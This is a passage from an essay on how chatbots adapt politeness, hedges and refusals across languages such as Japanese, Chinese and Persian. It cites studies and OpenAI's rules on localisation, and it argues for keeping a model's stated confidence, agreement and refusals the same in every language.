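### Native speakers and user settings

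Native speakers can catch errors that a table or a simulated listener would miss. Terranova and colleagues checked samples of their English and Italian phrases by hand, but checked the other five languages by translating the phrases back into English. They acknowledge that some errors may remain. Native test-writers would probably have noticed unnatural phrases. Native raters could also influence training if they see replies with different wordings and the hiring test doesn't screen out people who disagree with the developer.

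Users could also choose a style for themselves. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, suggest a menu with profiles such as "Japanese workplace" and "U.S. workplace". They didn't test a menu, but they did test instructions that could lie behind one. GPT-4.5 translated five emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese, including a refusal and a disagreement. Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated three versions of each email from 1 to 7:

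| Instructions to the model | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply with the email |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the email | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Translate it politely for a Japanese supervisor | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| The same, with an explanation of Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The gains were small, partly because the plain translation already did well. The participants weren't asked what the emails meant, so the ratings don't show whether they recognised the refusal. They also didn't see the English originals, so they couldn't tell when a translation had changed the facts.

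At least one translation added something the English didn't say. In the English request for a deadline extension, the delay comes from a dashboard that a colleague hasn't updated. The Japanese version produced with etiquette instructions adds *watashi no kakunin busoku*, "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as a Japanese way of softening a request, but a supervisor could take it as an admission of fault.

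If users can set how blunt a chatbot is, it doesn't have to infer what they want, but they have to know what they need. Someone who mistakes an implied refusal for advice has no reason to choose a blunter setting. A "gentle" setting could also introduce sycophancy if it made the chatbot agree more often, and many people might like it for that reason, as did many participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

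A chatbot might instead learn from each user. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a specially trained model described images to a human partner, and the pair communicated more successfully and efficiently over 20 rounds. In such a game, it quickly becomes clear whether the partner has understood, but a chatbot seldom finds out whether a user took "probably" to mean 50% or 70%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that memory will help models adapt to a user's norms of politeness but reports little evidence of this yet.

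### The dispute over adaptation

One side holds that an honest answer gives the reader the right belief, so using equivalent words in every language is not enough. A chatbot that is 70% sure and writes 可能 to readers who take it to mean 50% has misinformed them, even if every dictionary translates the word as "likely".

Taken literally, this principle would permit lying. Suppose a reader subtracts 20 percentage points from any confidence level an AI states. A chatbot that is 70% sure would have to say it was 90% sure to leave this reader 70% confident. If the reader found out, they would probably subtract even more next time.

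Supporters of adaptation can avoid this problem by aiming only for readers to understand correctly *how sure the model is*, leaving them to decide what to believe about the permit. This aim allows a developer to replace 可能 with a stronger phrase to convey 70% accurately. It doesn't allow a model to feign doubt just because Japanese readers rely on its answers more. A simulated listener should therefore estimate how sure the speaker sounds, whereas LACIE's listener decides whether to accept the answer.

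The other side worries about what a model would do if allowed to adapt its wording. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that models infer users' characteristics from indirect cues without being asked to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that such inference reduces people to "feature vectors", and cites research in which models linked names to cultural stereotypes.

Such guesses could easily make matters worse. Suppose a Chinese student in Britain asks a question in English, and the chatbot guesses her background from her name. Because readers in Jinan read "likely" as 50%, it writes "very likely" instead. But Salleh and colleagues found no significant difference in how Chinese and British accounting students in Britain read English terms. If she reads them as those students did, the chatbot has overstated its confidence.

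Even a correct guess about the user's culture may not help much. In Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues' *AI as a deliberative partner* (2025), 605 people from the United States, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua discussed issues such as abortion with Llama in their native languages. Some of the chatbots were instructed to present the range of views in the participant's country. Latin Americans were still more likely than Americans to label the replies culturally unknowledgeable. One Brazilian compared a reply to an essay for the national school exam. People in different countries may use such labels differently, but the result gives little reason to think that naming the user's culture in a prompt is enough.

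Opponents of adaptation also fear that chatbots would be less candid in some languages than in others. If a chatbot refuses openly in English but says in Japanese that a request "would be difficult", a Japanese speaker may not realise it has refused. A bilingual person who asked in both languages could reasonably complain that the English answer was more candid.

Supporters can answer that models already adapt. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, found that how closely models matched users' word use varied with the users' national culture. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that models also adjust to how polite a user is. A ban on deliberate adaptation would leave these adjustments in place with no one checking them. Even under a ban, a chatbot writing in Japanese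 would have to choose a level of formality.

Opponents' best reply is that a chatbot can follow the conventions of a language without guessing anything about the person. Everyone who gets an answer in Chinese can get the same hedge, chosen from a published table, whatever their name or nationality. This seems right to me as a default for wording, and it gives both sides most of what they want. Language is still an imperfect guide to culture. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own use of language and nationality as proxies for culture. People who want different wording could choose it in a setting.

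### Keeping the information the same

Conventions can vary safely only if some things stay fixed. A reasonable division would fix how sure the model is, whether it agrees and whether it will do what the user asked, and let everything else vary. Suppose the model is almost certain that the baker's two weeks is too short, is 70% sure that the permit takes about six, and won't write the reference in her former employer's name:

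| Information | English | Japanese, with a literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks is too short | "I see why you want to open before the holidays, but two weeks is too short." | *Osoreirimasu ga, nishūkan de wa tarimasen.* ("I am sorry to say this, but two weeks is not enough.") |
| 70% sure of six weeks | "It probably takes about six weeks (I'm about 70% sure)." | *Yaku rokushūkan kakaru mikomi desu (kakudo wa yaku 70% desu).* ("It is expected to take about six weeks; the certainty is about 70%.") |
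| Won't write the letter | "I won't write the reference in your former employer's name, but I can help you ask for one." | *Mōshiwake gozaimasen ga, suisenjō no daihitsu wa o-uke dekimasen. Irai no bunmen nara o-tetsudai shimasu.* ("I am very sorry, but I cannot accept writing the reference on someone's behalf. I can help with the wording of a request.") |

The Japanese version is more formal and apologises twice, while the English one shows some sympathy with the baker's plan. Both refuse explicitly. A Japanese company might well refuse with *itashikanemasu*, which is more formal than *dekimasen* and has no negative ending. Most native speakers would recognise it as a "no", but a migrant who learned Japanese as an adult might not.

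Researchers could test the division by showing each version to native speakers and asking how long the permit takes, how sure the chatbot is and whether it will write the letter. If English readers put its confidence at 70% and Japanese readers at 55%, the wording needs to change, even if both groups find it polite. Adding second-language readers would show whether migrants understand the conventions too. Tenzer and colleagues' email would fail this test if readers of the Japanese version said the sender had caused the delay.

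### OpenAI's rules on tone and localisation

OpenAI has adopted a similar division for ChatGPT. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that localisation, meaning adaptation to a country, may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching approaches. The commitment on facts covers products OpenAI provides directly to consumers, so it doesn't necessarily bind other companies that build on its models.

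The rule doesn't specify where tone ends and substance begins. For many readers, translating "likely" as 可能 would lower the probability they infer from 70% to 50%, even though it looks like only a change of language.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how the company's models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, the rules against lying and sycophancy are "user-level", but expressing uncertainty is only a "guideline". Context alone can override a guideline, while only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. So a model has more freedom to drop a hedge because of a user's apparent preferences than to start agreeing with the user.

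The Spec also sets a default style, which OpenAI describes as warm, empathetic and helpful, and covers how that style can change. In March 2026, OpenAI added that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so they can question whether that treatment is fair. Silently adapting to a guess about someone's culture would be hard to reconcile with this principle. A visible setting, or the same conventions for everyone who uses a language, would fit it much better.

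### When courtesy and information can't be separated

Some phrases are polite because they leave information out. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists being vague, ambiguous or incomplete among its politeness strategies, with examples such as "I kind of disagree". The words "kind of" make the disagreement gentler but also make it sound weaker, so the reader can't tell how much the speaker disagrees. Removing them makes the sentence clearer but blunter.

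Indirect refusals have the same problem. Prime Minister Sato's *zensho shimasu* ("I'll take care of it") was polite because it left the "no" unspoken. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who, asked whether a report will be ready by five, hesitates by saying *kanō desu* ("it is possible"). They didn't test how people interpret this reply, and in other situations it could be a plain yes. If a chatbot added "but it won't be ready", the reply would be clear but would lose the indirectness that made it polite.

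Explaining a refusal can help the user but also insult her. If the chatbot tells the baker that a letter in her employer's name would be a forgery, she learns why rephrasing the request won't help, but she may also feel accused of dishonesty. Leaving out the reason avoids offending her in this way, but she may not realize that rephrasing won't help.

In Persian taarof, repeating an offer is polite and shows that the first offer was sincere. A chatbot that always offers help once treats everyone alike, but some Persian speakers may conclude that the offer was only a formality.

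In cases like these, the choice should depend on what the reader might do next. If someone could miss a deadline, delay medical treatment or wait for a letter that will never come, the chatbot should state the information plainly, even if that may sound less polite. When someone shares a poem they wrote for fun, a vague compliment does little harm, and they can ask for a franker opinion.
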